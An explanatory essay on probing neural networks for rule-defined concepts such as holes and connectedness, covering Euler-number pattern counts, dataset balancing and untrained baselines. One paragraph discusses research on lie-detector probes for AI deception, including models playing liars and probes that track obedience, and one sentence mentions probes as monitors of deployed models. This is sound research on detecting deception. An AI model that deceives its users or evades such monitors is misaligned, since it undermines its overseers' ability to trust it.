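# Probing neural networks for concepts defined by a rule, such as holes and connectedness in the input

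## What a probe is and why rule-defined concepts are useful

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen concept from a neural network's internal activity, while the network itself stays unchanged. The concept is usually an intermediate one, meaning a property of the input that the network might work out on the way to its answer, such as whether a drawn shape has a hole, whether two points in a maze are connected, or whether a square on a game board is empty. For each of these concepts, a short program called a labelling rule can compute the exact value for any input without human judgment. Holes and connectedness are also topological features, which means that stretching or bending a shape does not change them, but tearing or gluing it can.

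A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, written *h*. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is right often enough, but it usually doesn't directly constrain the layers in between. The entries of *h* come with no labels for what they represent, so we need a separate tool to interpret them.

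### Fitting a linear probe

Take a network that sorts black-and-white drawings into categories, and suppose the question is whether its fifth layer registers the presence of a hole. First freeze the network, so that nothing done later can alter its weights. Run some thousands of drawings through it and store, for each one, the activation *h* of the fifth layer together with a label *y*, which is 1 if the drawing has a hole and 0 if it has none. Set part of this collection aside. On the rest, fit

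p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *w* holds one weight for every entry of *h*, *b* is a single number, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. We fit the probe by choosing *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability the probe gave to the correct label). We then measure its accuracy on the drawings set aside. If half of them have holes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Some studies instead report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked positive example scores higher than a randomly picked negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. For a concept with more than two values, such as the number of holes, *w* becomes a matrix and the softmax function replaces the sigmoid.

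The probability crosses one half where w·h + b = 0, which is a flat surface in the space of activations. This severely limits what a linear probe can detect, as an example with four images shows. The first image has a ring on the left, and the second has the same ring on the right. The third contains the left halves of both rings and the fourth contains the right halves, with every half in its original position. The first two images have a hole each, and the last two have none. But both pairs contain exactly the same black pixels in total, so for any *w* and *b*, the scores of the first two images add up to the same sum as the scores of the last two. The scores therefore can't both be positive for one pair and both negative for the other, so no linear probe on raw pixels can detect holes in general. If a linear probe on the fifth layer classifies all four images correctly, the layers before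 the probe have done computation that the probe could not do.

Those layers cannot have added information. Alain and Bengio (2016) made this point in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Under this theorem, if Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures the information that two quantities share. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. The point is especially clear for a rule-defined concept, because the pixels completely determine the label. It is therefore useful to say that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. Saying that a layer "contains" the concept means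 little, because all the information needed to determine the label was already in the input.

### From one layer to all of them

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces the practice of training classifiers on internal vectors to 2015 work on the vectors that language systems use for words. Alain and Bengio later proposed the linear probe for image networks, and their method of fitting a separate probe at every layer became standard. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

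Alain and Bengio's best-known measurements come from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks and 31% after the last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next. Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability rises with depth. Part of the fall in error may be due to the size of the probe's input. They averaged each channel of the activation over the image before probing, which gave the probe 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error still fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so input size cannot explain the whole fall.

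A second reservation, which matters more for intermediate concepts, is that the labels in these experiments were the classes the network was trained to output. Training pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable, so it is not very surprising that they become more separable layer by layer. Training does not similarly push the network to keep the output of a hole detector in a middle layer readable up to the last layer, so probe accuracy for holes could well rise and then fall. This is a good reason to probe every layer. Recent studies that do so often summarise the accuracy curve with a few numbers. For example, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) fits one linear probe per layer of a language model and reports, among other numbers, the peak layer and the onset layer, defined as the first to reach 60% test accuracy.

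Probing each layer in turn can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the network's output. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, far too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own between *h* and the prediction. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, studied the chess program Stockfish with a linear probe, a decision-tree model and a small network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. The last two can draw nonlinear boundaries, so they can find a concept that the network encodes in a form a linear probe would miss. But they can also compute the concept themselves. A sufficiently large probe could learn to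 detect holes straight from the pixels, and its score would then reflect the probe's ability rather than the network's. Alain and Bengio objected to extra layers for a more practical reason. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum, and adding layers removes that guarantee.

Belinkov reports a contrary argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe available is preferable because it gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds about the concept. This estimate seems less interesting for rule-defined concepts. The input is already known to contain all the information needed to determine the concept, and in deeper layers the estimate can show only whether that information has been lost.

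In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rank probes "among the most widely used tools" for analysing networks. Checkervarty (2026) describes their growing use as live monitors of deployed language models in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*.

### What a labelling rule adds

Errors in human labels limit how high any probe can score. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten popular test sets. If a share *e* of two-valued labels is wrong at random and a probe's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With one label in ten wrong, a perfect probe would score 90%, and a probe with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86%.

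Often an example has no correct label. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) lists sentiment analysis, which is deciding whether a text is positive or negative in tone, as a task where annotators make a subjective judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two collections of human preferences between AI responses, and that plain error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

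Honesty is even harder to label, because the label depends on what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model told to play a liar may be deceiving someone, or it may be following instructions in fiction. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had to decide whose beliefs counted before they could label anything, and chose those of the model's default assistant persona. Another team could reasonably choose differently. When a probe for honesty scores badly, the network may lack the concept or the labels may not capture it, and we can't tell which from the score. A rule determines the labels for holes, so bad labels would not explain a low score there.

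A rule also makes it easy to label many examples. Pálsson and Björnsson sampled a million chess positions for their probes, with concepts such as "only one side has a pair of bishops" that a few lines of code can check. By contrast, Checkervarty's test set for whether a reply follows the user's instruction has 1,188 conversations. Two language models had to confirm each label, and a person then checked a large sample by hand.

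The greatest advantage of rule-defined concepts is probably that researchers can construct exact counterexamples. Suppose that in some set of drawings, the shapes with holes also tend to have more black pixels. A probe that seems to detect holes may then be detecting the amount of ink. To test this, researchers can erase a thin cut through a ring, which removes the hole but barely changes the amount of ink. The rule determines the new label, so they can repeat the edit on ten thousand drawings without labeling any by hand. Board games offer the same control. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a network trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. They sorted illegal moves by the rule broken: placing a disc on an occupied square, or placing one on an empty square without trapping any opposing discs. Within the second group, they also identified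 moves that would have been legal on the opponent's turn. Labeling these turn violations by hand would be tedious, but the rules of the game define them exactly. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and also separated the kinds of violation.

Counterexamples are possible for honesty too, but they are harder to devise. To test whether lie detectors were tracking obedience instead of honesty, von Klinski and colleagues wrote questions where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. This was one of three such tests, and each of the eight existing probes they examined failed at least one.

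Labels defined by a rule still depend on human choices. *Position* (2026) argues that every ground truth is a human construction, including those in synthetic data and simulations. This applies to holes to a modest extent, because somebody must decide whether two pixels that touch only at a corner are joined and which drawings to generate. But these decisions are explicit, and anyone can change one and rerun the experiment.

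### Topology of the input and topology of the activations

Probing for a topological feature tests whether a network represents the topology of each single input, such as the one hole in a drawing. Studies based on persistent homology, a method for estimating the shape of a scattered set of points, use much the same vocabulary but measure the shape of the cloud formed by the activations of many inputs, with each activation as one point. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the number of connected components (separate pieces) and holes in such clouds from layer to layer. They found that well-trained classifiers simplify the clouds, in most cases until each class forms a single piece without holes. They explicitly contrast their approach with following one image through the network. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, apply persistent homology to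 connected components only, to see how classes separate; despite the name, their tool does not look for holes in pictures. The shape of the activation cloud is independent of whether the network represents the topology of each input. A network that sorts cats from dogs may gather all its cat activations into one piece while representing nothing about the topology of any photograph, and a network that counts holes perfectly may have activation clouds of any shape.

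### Four claims that a probe score might support

Suppose the linear probe on the fifth layer scores 95% on held-out drawings. This score directly supports the modest claim that a linear probe can decode the concept from that layer, at least for drawings like those in the test.

To tell whether training made a concept decodable, researchers need to compare the probe's score with the score of a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Layers with random weights also transform their input, which can make a concept easier to decode. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the untrained layers.

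Another claim is that the network computes the concept by a general method rather than a shortcut. A shortcut is a simpler property, such as the amount of ink in the example above, that matches the concept on most of the training data but differs from it elsewhere. A probe can reach the 95% on a network that tracks ink. A general method would also work on spirals, nested rings, and shapes from a drawing program not used in training.

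The final claim is that the network uses the concept to produce its output. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained the network of the chess program Stockfish without positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops, and separately without those in which only one side had a pair of knights. Removing the bishop positions lowered the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by about 22 points, and removing the knight positions lowered it by about 10. Yet probes had detected the two concepts in the original network with nearly identical accuracy. Retraining is an indirect test because it may also deprive the network of related knowledge. A more direct test is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

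A later claim in this list can be true even when an earlier one is false. A network can rely heavily on a shortcut, so that the probe reads something the network uses but that is not the concept. The later layers may use information that random early layers had already exposed. And a network might compute holes by a general method but store the result in a form that no linear probe can read.

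## Turning a rule into labels and a fair set of examples

A short procedure called flood fill can label the pieces and holes of any black-and-white drawing. It scans the image until it finds an unlabelled black pixel, which it labels 1. It gives the same label to that pixel's black neighbours, then to their black neighbours, and so on until none are left. These pixels form one connected component. The scan then resumes, and label 2 starts at the next unlabelled black pixel. When the scan ends, the number of labels is the number of components.

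Running the same flood fill on the white pixels, after adding a white border around the image, finds the holes. One white region is the outside of the drawing, and the others are holes. In a 3×3 black ring with an empty centre, the black fill finds one component of eight pixels. The white fill finds two regions, the 16 border pixels and the centre pixel, so the ring has one hole. Flood fill also works on graphs, where the edges determine which nodes are neighbours.

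### Whether diagonal pixels touch

Under 4-connectivity, a pixel's neighbours are the four that share a side with it. 8-connectivity also counts the four that share only a corner. Black and white need opposite conventions, as a diamond of four black pixels around one white pixel shows. If diagonal contact joins both colours, the black pixels form a closed loop, yet there is no hole because the white centre connects to the outside through its corners. If diagonal contact joins neither colour, the four black pixels are disconnected from one another yet enclose a hole. Either choice of opposite conventions gives a consistent answer. The diamond is one piece with one hole under 8-connectivity for black and 4-connectivity for white, and four pieces with no hole under the reverse.

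Yao, He and colleagues (2015), in *A novel bit-quad-based Euler number computing algorithm*, pair 8-connected objects with 4-connected holes. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, count two squares as adjacent only if they share an edge. Vilfan (1972), in *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, uses the same convention for black squares and warns that two apparent holes in one of his example patterns count as one because they meet at a corner. He adds that this difficulty disappears when holes are large enough. A probing experiment could avoid the ambiguity by labeling every drawing under both conventions and discarding those where the answers differ. Scanned handwriting needs a similar check on the brightness level that separates black from white, because a slightly different level can open or close a thin loop.

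### The Euler number

The Euler number *E* of a drawing is its number of components minus its number of holes. It can also be computed without finding either. Treat each black pixel as a filled square, and count the distinct corners (vertices, *V*), sides (edges, *D*) and squares (faces, *F*), with shared corners and sides counted once. Then

E = V − D + F.

The 3×3 ring has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 8 faces, so E = 16 − 24 + 8 = 0. This agrees with one component minus one hole.

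The formula works because each part added to the drawing changes the number of components minus holes by one. A new vertex adds a component, which raises the total by one. A new edge lowers it by one, because it either joins two components or closes a loop and creates a hole. A face fills a hole, which raises the total by one. Pixels that meet only at a corner share a vertex here, so the formula gives the answer for 8-connectivity. Yao and colleagues use a different graph, in which the black pixels are the vertices and small triangles are the faces. Their counts for the ring would be 8 − 12 + 4, which is also 0.

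An even simpler method counts small patterns. Gray (1971), in *Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions*, showed that the Euler number is "locally countable", as are area and perimeter. Slide a 2×2 window over every position in the image, including those that overlap the white border. Let N₁ be the number of windows with exactly one black pixel, N₃ the number with exactly three, and N_D the number with two black pixels on a diagonal. In the form that Yao and colleagues attribute to Gray, with these symbols in place of theirs,

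E = (N₁ − N₃ − 2N_D) / 4.

The ring and its border make a 5×5 image with 16 window positions. Four windows contain one black pixel, at the outer corners of the ring. Four contain three black pixels and the empty centre. The other eight contain two black pixels side by side, which the formula ignores. So E = (4 − 4)/4 = 0.

A window with one black pixel marks a corner that points outward, and a window with three marks one that points inward. Outward corners outnumber inward ones by four around the outer boundary of any piece, however crooked, and the reverse is true around a hole, which is why the formula divides by four. The diagonal windows contain two corners each, and the connectivity convention determines which way they point, so the sign of the last term changes to plus for 4-connectivity. Debian's copy of the source code for Octave, a numerical program, has both versions. The diamond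 has N₁ = 8 and N_D = 4, which correctly gives (8 − 8)/4 = 0 for 8-connectivity and (8 + 8)/4 = 4 for 4-connectivity.

Yao and colleagues reduced the count to two patterns. They add one for every window whose only black pixel is at the bottom right, and subtract one for every window with white at the top left and black at the top right and bottom left. In the second pattern, the bottom-right pixel can be either colour. Each pattern occurs once in the ring. Their program inspects only 1.75 pixels per window on average, so labelling a million drawings takes little compute.

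The Euler number alone does not give the number of holes. Octave Forge's manual page *Function File* has an example shaped like an 8, with an Euler number of 1 − 2 = −1. Two separate pieces with three holes between them would have the same value. But the pattern count is a useful check on flood fill. If the number of components minus the number of holes differs from *E* for any image, there is a mistake, quite possibly a mismatch in the diagonal convention.

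### What local counts cannot determine

Minsky and Papert studied which properties of an image a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, can detect by combining many small tests. Each test depends on at most *k* pixels, which may lie anywhere in the image, and the perceptron outputs yes if a weighted sum of the results exceeds a threshold. The order of a property is the smallest *k* that suffices. Convexity has order at most three, because it is enough to look for two black pixels with a white pixel at their midpoint. Connectedness has no finite order, so the tests must involve more and more pixels as images grow.

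Their proof uses drawings on a grid with 2*m* + 1 rows. The odd-numbered rows are completely black, which leaves *m* gap rows between these horizontal bars. The drawing is connected exactly when every gap row contains at least one black pixel. If a weighted sum of tests on at most *k* pixels each could decide this, then its average over all ways of shuffling the pixels within each gap row could too, because shuffling never changes the correct answer. This average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in x₁ to x_m, the numbers of black pixels in the gap rows.

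Let xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))², which is always a possible value if the rows are 4m² pixels wide. When *t* is 1, 3, 5, …, 2m − 1, one of the gap rows is empty and the polynomial must not exceed the threshold. When *t* is 0, 2, 4, …, 2m, every gap row contains a pixel and the polynomial must exceed it. The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold 2m times, so its degree in *t* is at least 2m. This substitution at most doubles the original degree, so 2k ≥ 2m and k ≥ m. The size of the tests needed therefore grows without limit as the number of bars increases.

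Suppose, for example, that there are three gap rows with four pixels each. One drawing has 4, 1 and 1 black pixels in these rows, so it is connected. Another has 3, 3 and 0, so it is not. Both have six black pixels in the gap rows, which form six pairs within the same row and nine pairs across different rows. After the averaging, tests on one or two pixels can detect only these counts, so they can't tell the drawings apart.

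The Euler number, by contrast, can be computed from terms that each involve at most four pixels. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, restates the theorems behind this from Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. For 4-connectivity, the Euler number equals the number of black pixels, minus the number of pairs of black pixels that share a side, plus the number of entirely black 2×2 blocks (8 − 8 + 0 = 0 for the ring). The theorems also show that any other topological property whose order stays bounded as the image grows must be a function of the Euler number. Mycielski (1972), in *Book Reviews*, reports that on an n × n grid, the order of connectedness grows at least in proportion to *n*.

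Vilfan studied a machine that counts how often every pattern of a fixed size occurs in the image and can then run any program on those counts, not just take a weighted sum. It can compute the Euler number but still not connectedness. To prove that it cannot compute connectedness, he drew two figures, one connected and one not, that contain every 2×2 pattern equally often. Enlarging both figures *k* times makes their counts match for windows up to *k* + 1 pixels wide.

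Despite both results, connectedness can be computed with little memory. Minsky and Papert described a program that scans the image, traces each boundary it meets, and needs to remember only two positions at a time, or about 40 bits for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The difficulty is that the steps depend on one another, as in flood fill. Their theorem doesn't cover deep networks, where many layers follow the first local tests.

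### Choosing a concept that local counts don't give away

These results matter because a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, is well suited to counting local patterns. Averaging its output over the image gives something close to a pattern count. In *Learning an Artificial Neural Network to Discover Combinations of Bit-Quads*, Arce Vega, Sossa Azuela and colleagues trained a small network to find a combination of 2×2 patterns that yields the Euler number. No linear probe on raw pixels can separate the ring and half-ring images, but the Euler number separates them easily because it is 0 for the whole rings and 2 for the pairs of half rings.

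Whether a concept has this weakness depends on both the concept and the drawings. If every drawing is a single piece, the number of holes is 1 − *E*, so local counts determine it and it may be decodable even from an untrained network. If no drawing has holes, the number of pieces is *E*, and connectedness is just as easy to decode. Experimenters can avoid this only by varying both the number of pieces and the number of holes.

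| Drawing | Pieces | Holes | Euler number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid disc | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two discs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Disc beside a ring | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rings | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the concept is connectedness, the Euler number is enough to label every drawing in a collection of single discs and pairs of discs. It doesn't help in a collection with equal numbers of single discs, discs beside rings, single rings and pairs of rings, because half of the drawings with each Euler number are connected. The number of holes still carries some information about connectedness. This is unavoidable because the number of pieces equals the Euler number plus the number of holes, so among drawings with the same Euler number, those with more pieces also have more holes. This matters less, because the number of holes can't be computed by counting local patterns either when the number of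 pieces varies. A probe that succeeds on the second collection is therefore better evidence of a computation beyond pattern counting, provided the drawings don't differ in some simpler way.

### When the class gives the label away

Handwritten digits show how a concept can follow from the classes a network was trained to recognise. The digits 0, 6 and 9 usually have one hole, 8 has two, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 usually have none. People write 4 with an open or a closed top, and some add a loop to the foot of a 2. Suppose we probe a digit classifier for the number of holes, using a dataset where all ten digits are equally common, half of the 4s are closed, and 98% of the other digits have their usual number of holes. A probe that identified only the digit and gave its usual number of holes would be right 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93% of the time, without any information about the topology of the particular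 drawing.

A linear probe can detect whether a drawing has any holes by adding together the directions for 0, 6, 8 and 9. Such a probe is easy to find in the last layers, because training has made the digits linearly separable there.

Open and closed 4s can show whether a probe detects the hole or only the digit. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only the digit scores 50%. The same holds for 2s with and without a loop. But a probe fitted to 4s could still pick up a difference in handwriting style, since people who close the top may also slant their strokes. A stricter test is to fit the probe on 4s and test it on 2s, where the loop is in a different place and is made by a different pen movement. Failure would not be very surprising, because training rewards the classifier for giving both kinds of 4 the same output, so its later layers may well discard the difference.

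### Matching, balancing and holding out

A cut that removes a ring's hole also creates two stroke ends, and a probe could detect those ends instead of the missing hole. A good set of examples therefore includes rings with two short tails, which have both a hole and two stroke ends. It also includes rings with a notch cut only partway through the stroke, so that signs of erasing appear with both labels. The original and edited versions of a drawing should both go into the fitting set or both into the test set. Otherwise the test set will contain near copies of drawings used to fit the probe.

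The amount of ink is the first thing to balance between the labels. Minsky and Papert proved that if a property doesn't depend on position, a weighted sum of single pixels can only compare the black area with a threshold, so ink is the simplest shortcut. In a ring of 200 pixels with a stroke three pixels thick, a cut two pixels wide removes six pixels, or 3% of the ink. Adding six pixels elsewhere along the stroke restores the total. Perimeter should be balanced next, because it can also be counted locally. A ring has a much longer boundary than a solid disc with the same amount of ink, so a better match for the ring is a copy with a cut in it, which has nearly the same boundary length. The height, width and position of the drawing should also have the same distribution for both labels. The balance can be checked by fitting a simple classifier to these measurements alone. If it beats guessing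 on new drawings, the set still contains a shortcut.

The labels need balancing too. Pálsson and Björnsson say the usual practice for two-valued concepts is to discard examples of the more common value until both are equally frequent. They also invented a chess concept, exactly five pawns on dark squares, that they expected to be irrelevant to evaluating a position. Such concepts are a useful comparison when a probe scores well on the concept of interest.

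Matching removes only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A drawing program may, for example, always place holes near the centre or draw closed curves more smoothly than open ones. All images from that program will share these regularities, so a random split into fitting and test sets cannot expose them. An out-of-family test can expose them because its images come from a generator that was not used to train the network or fit the probe. One generator might draw thick curves, another polygons, and a third might turn random noise into black and white. Yao and colleagues used this kind of noise as a severe test of their algorithm because the components in it have complicated shapes. They made 41 such images at different densities, and added patterns resembling saw teeth, checkerboards, stairs and honeycombs. A probe for holes could be tested on the same variety of images. Positions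 in the board game Hex need similar care, since randomly filled boards differ from those that arise in play.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also recommends testing probes on data from outside the original distribution. It notes that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily find a spurious correlation. It suggests varying the test data in ways specific to the task, which for holes would include stroke thickness, hole size, and the number of pieces.

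### Trains with a written set of definitions

The XTRAINS dataset applies labelling rules to concepts more complicated than holes. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes its 500,000 generated images, each 152 by 152 pixels, which show simple trains against fragments of photographs. The trains vary in the number and length of their wagons, the shapes of their walls and roofs, their wheels and their cargo. Each image comes with 39 yes-or-no attributes and 8 numerical ones.

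An ontology, a set of formal definitions, connects the attributes. For example, a train with both a reinforced wagon and a passenger wagon is a war train. War trains and empty trains make up type A. A long train has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any length. The generator supplies some labels directly, such as the number of wagons, and a reasoning program derives others from the definitions.

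de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used the dataset in *Aligning artificial neural networks and ontologies towards explainable AI* (2021). They trained small classifiers to map the internal state of an image network to concepts in the ontology, and then used the definitions to justify the network's output. For example, suppose that a network assigns an image to type A, while probes on its activations detect a reinforced wagon and a passenger wagon. The definitions imply that the train is a war train and therefore of type A. This gives a valid argument for the answer, although the network may have reached it another way. The problem with digits can also recur here. Every war train is of type A, so a probe for war trains may partly detect the class. Comparing war trains with empty trains would remove this clue, because both belong to type A.

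An exact definition doesn't prevent shortcuts in the sample. According to the published probabilities, about half of the trains have three or more wagons, which makes them long by definition. About 36% have two wagons, and each wagon is long with probability one third. If the lengths are independent, one in nine of these trains has two long wagons and so also qualifies as long. "At least three wagons" and "long train" therefore differ on only about 4% of images, and a probe that detected the first would score about 96% on the second. Two-wagon trains would provide a much better test. The dataset's generator is public and adjustable, so researchers can produce as many as they need.

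The images also contain deliberate noise, with up to 10% of a train's pixels missing. The label still describes the complete train, which is reasonable for wagons and wheels but would be a serious mistake for holes. In a closed outline 50 pixels long and one pixel thick, any missing pixel opens a gap. If each pixel had a 10% chance of disappearing, the outline would stay closed with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Labels for topological features must therefore come from the final image, after any noise, rotation or resizing.

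### Concepts that nobody thought to define

However good the examples are, probing "can only identify concepts that we were already looking for", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. They describe a small network that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A researcher might well have labelled the carries and probed for them, since a person might solve the problem by carrying. The network had instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards.

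This objection is strong against attempts to fully explain what a network computes. It is weaker when researchers test whether the network represents one particular structure, such as the holes in its input, because they choose that hypothesis in advance and the experiment can count against it.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest methods that build probing datasets automatically, which would allow a wider search. Rule-defined concepts seem well suited to this because each new concept needs only another short program. The definitions in XTRAINS, for example, could be combined into thousands of concepts. But if 1,000 irrelevant concepts were tested and the test wrongly accepted 1% of them, about ten would pass by chance, so any discovery would need to be confirmed on new data.

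Other methods start from the network. In sparse dictionary learning, for example, researchers look for a large set of directions such that a few of them can approximate each activation, then try to work out what each direction represents. Sharkey and colleagues judge that current methods of this type lack solid theoretical foundations. The approach can still, in principle, go beyond existing human concepts, and there is some evidence for this from chess. Pálsson and Björnsson cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts beyond human knowledge and taught them to top grandmasters. Once researchers can describe an unexpected feature precisely enough to write a rule for it, they can generate matched examples and test the description as they would for any other concept.

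## Ruling out that the probe or the input did the work

The input X completely determines a rule-defined label Y, so the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average number of bits needed to specify Y once X is known, is 0. If a layer gives every drawing in a collection a different activation *h*, then *h* identifies the drawing, so H(Y|h) = 0 too. A perfect probe therefore exists, because it could look up which drawing produced *h* and run flood fill on that drawing. The same argument works for a layer with random weights, and for any other rule, such as whether the number of black pixels is prime.

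In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proved the equivalent result for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences have the same vectors, the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Measuring that information is pointless because we already know the answer. They recommended instead studying how easily the information can be extracted, but did not define "easily".

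Their own measurements departed from the theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so they must hold at least as much information about its part of speech. Yet BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, even though each estimate used the best of 50 deep probes. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT's vectors, compared with 0.23 with fastText's. With limited data, even powerful probes partly measure how easy the information is to extract.

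Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition that fits this. Choose a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_𝒱(Y|X) be the lowest average cross-entropy that any of them can reach when it sees X, and H_𝒱(Y|∅) the lowest without X. The usable information is

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y|∅) − H_𝒱(Y|X).

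If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this equals the ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family it can be much smaller. For example, suppose the four images of rings and half rings from the first section are equally likely. The pixels determine whether there is a hole, so they hold 1 bit of ordinary information about it. But any linear probe on the pixels gives the two images with holes the same total score as the two without. Its best prediction is therefore a probability of one half for all four, which has a loss of 1 bit per image, the same as guessing. This means the pixels hold zero usable information for a linear probe, while the output of a layer that computes the Euler number holds the full 1 bit.

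*Data Checklist* (2024) states that a feature "can only make existing information more usable". Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. For rule-defined concepts, a probe score therefore measures how easily one kind of probe can extract the concept, and a comparison is needed to show whether training affected the score.

### What random filters already provide

An untrained layer can make a topological feature very easy to read. One example is a convolutional layer whose 2×2 filters have random weights, followed by average pooling. At each position, a filter takes a weighted sum of the four pixels, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. The pooling then averages each filter's results over the whole image.

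Four black-or-white pixels can form only 16 patterns, so each filter has only 16 possible outputs. Its pooled output is a weighted sum of the 16 pattern counts, and each random filter weights them differently. With enough filters, usually a few dozen, a linear probe can combine these sums to recover any count, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The Euler number is also a weighted sum of pattern counts, so the probe can compute it exactly even though nothing but the probe has been trained.

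With well-chosen weights, two filters are enough. Let *a* and *b* be the top pixels of a window and *c* and *d* the bottom ones, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Then the two patterns that Yao and colleagues count give

E = Σ max(0, d − a − b − c) − Σ max(0, b + c − a − 1),

where both sums run over all windows. Each expression equals 1 for its own pattern and 0 for every other. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is essential. Without it, every pooled output would depend only on the amount of ink.

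If every drawing is a single piece, it has n = 1 − E holes, and a linear probe can classify the exact number. It gives the answer "*k* holes" the score 2kn − k², which is linear in n and highest when k = n. With two holes, for example, the scores for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 3, 4 and 3. A probe could therefore count holes perfectly in an untrained network. Most handwritten digits are single pieces, so a high score for holes in a digit classifier is by itself very little evidence that the network learned about holes. Removing the pooling would not help, because a linear probe can pool the features itself by giving every position the same weight.

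Varying the number of pieces prevents this. Suppose a collection contains drawings with one, two or three pieces and zero, one or two holes, with all nine combinations equally common. Their Euler numbers are as follows.

| | No holes | One hole | Two holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two pieces | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three pieces | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Euler number takes five different values, so a probe that uses only this number can get at most five of the nine combinations right, one for each value. Its best accuracy for the number of holes is therefore 5/9, or 56%, compared with 33% for guessing. An experimenter who didn't know about the pattern counts might take the extra 23 points as a sign of learning.

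Even 56% is only a rough guide to how well a probe can do on the random layer. In a real collection, three-piece drawings may have longer outlines than one-piece drawings, and the pattern counts would also reflect that difference. It is safer to measure the baseline by fitting a probe to the random layer.

### Raw inputs and untrained copies

A linear probe on the raw input is the simplest baseline. If it does as well as the probe on the fifth layer, the probe didn't need the network's processing. But even an untrained layer can easily beat this baseline. On carefully matched one-piece drawings, a probe on the pixels might score close to chance while a probe on random filters scores 100%. If we compared only with the pixels, we would wrongly conclude that the random layer had learned to count holes.

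An untrained copy of the network is a much better comparison, because it includes everything that the architecture and random weights contribute. Random weights differ from one draw to the next, so the comparison should use several copies. It should also include every layer, because many random layers in a row can garble the input. The concept might be easy to read from the first untrained layer but not from the fifth, and comparing the trained fifth layer only with the untrained fifth layer would then set the baseline too low. The best untrained layer is probably the fairest baseline.

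If a probe predicts the label more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained copy, training has made the label easier to predict. But training may have done this only by making a shortcut, such as the amount of ink, easier to decode.

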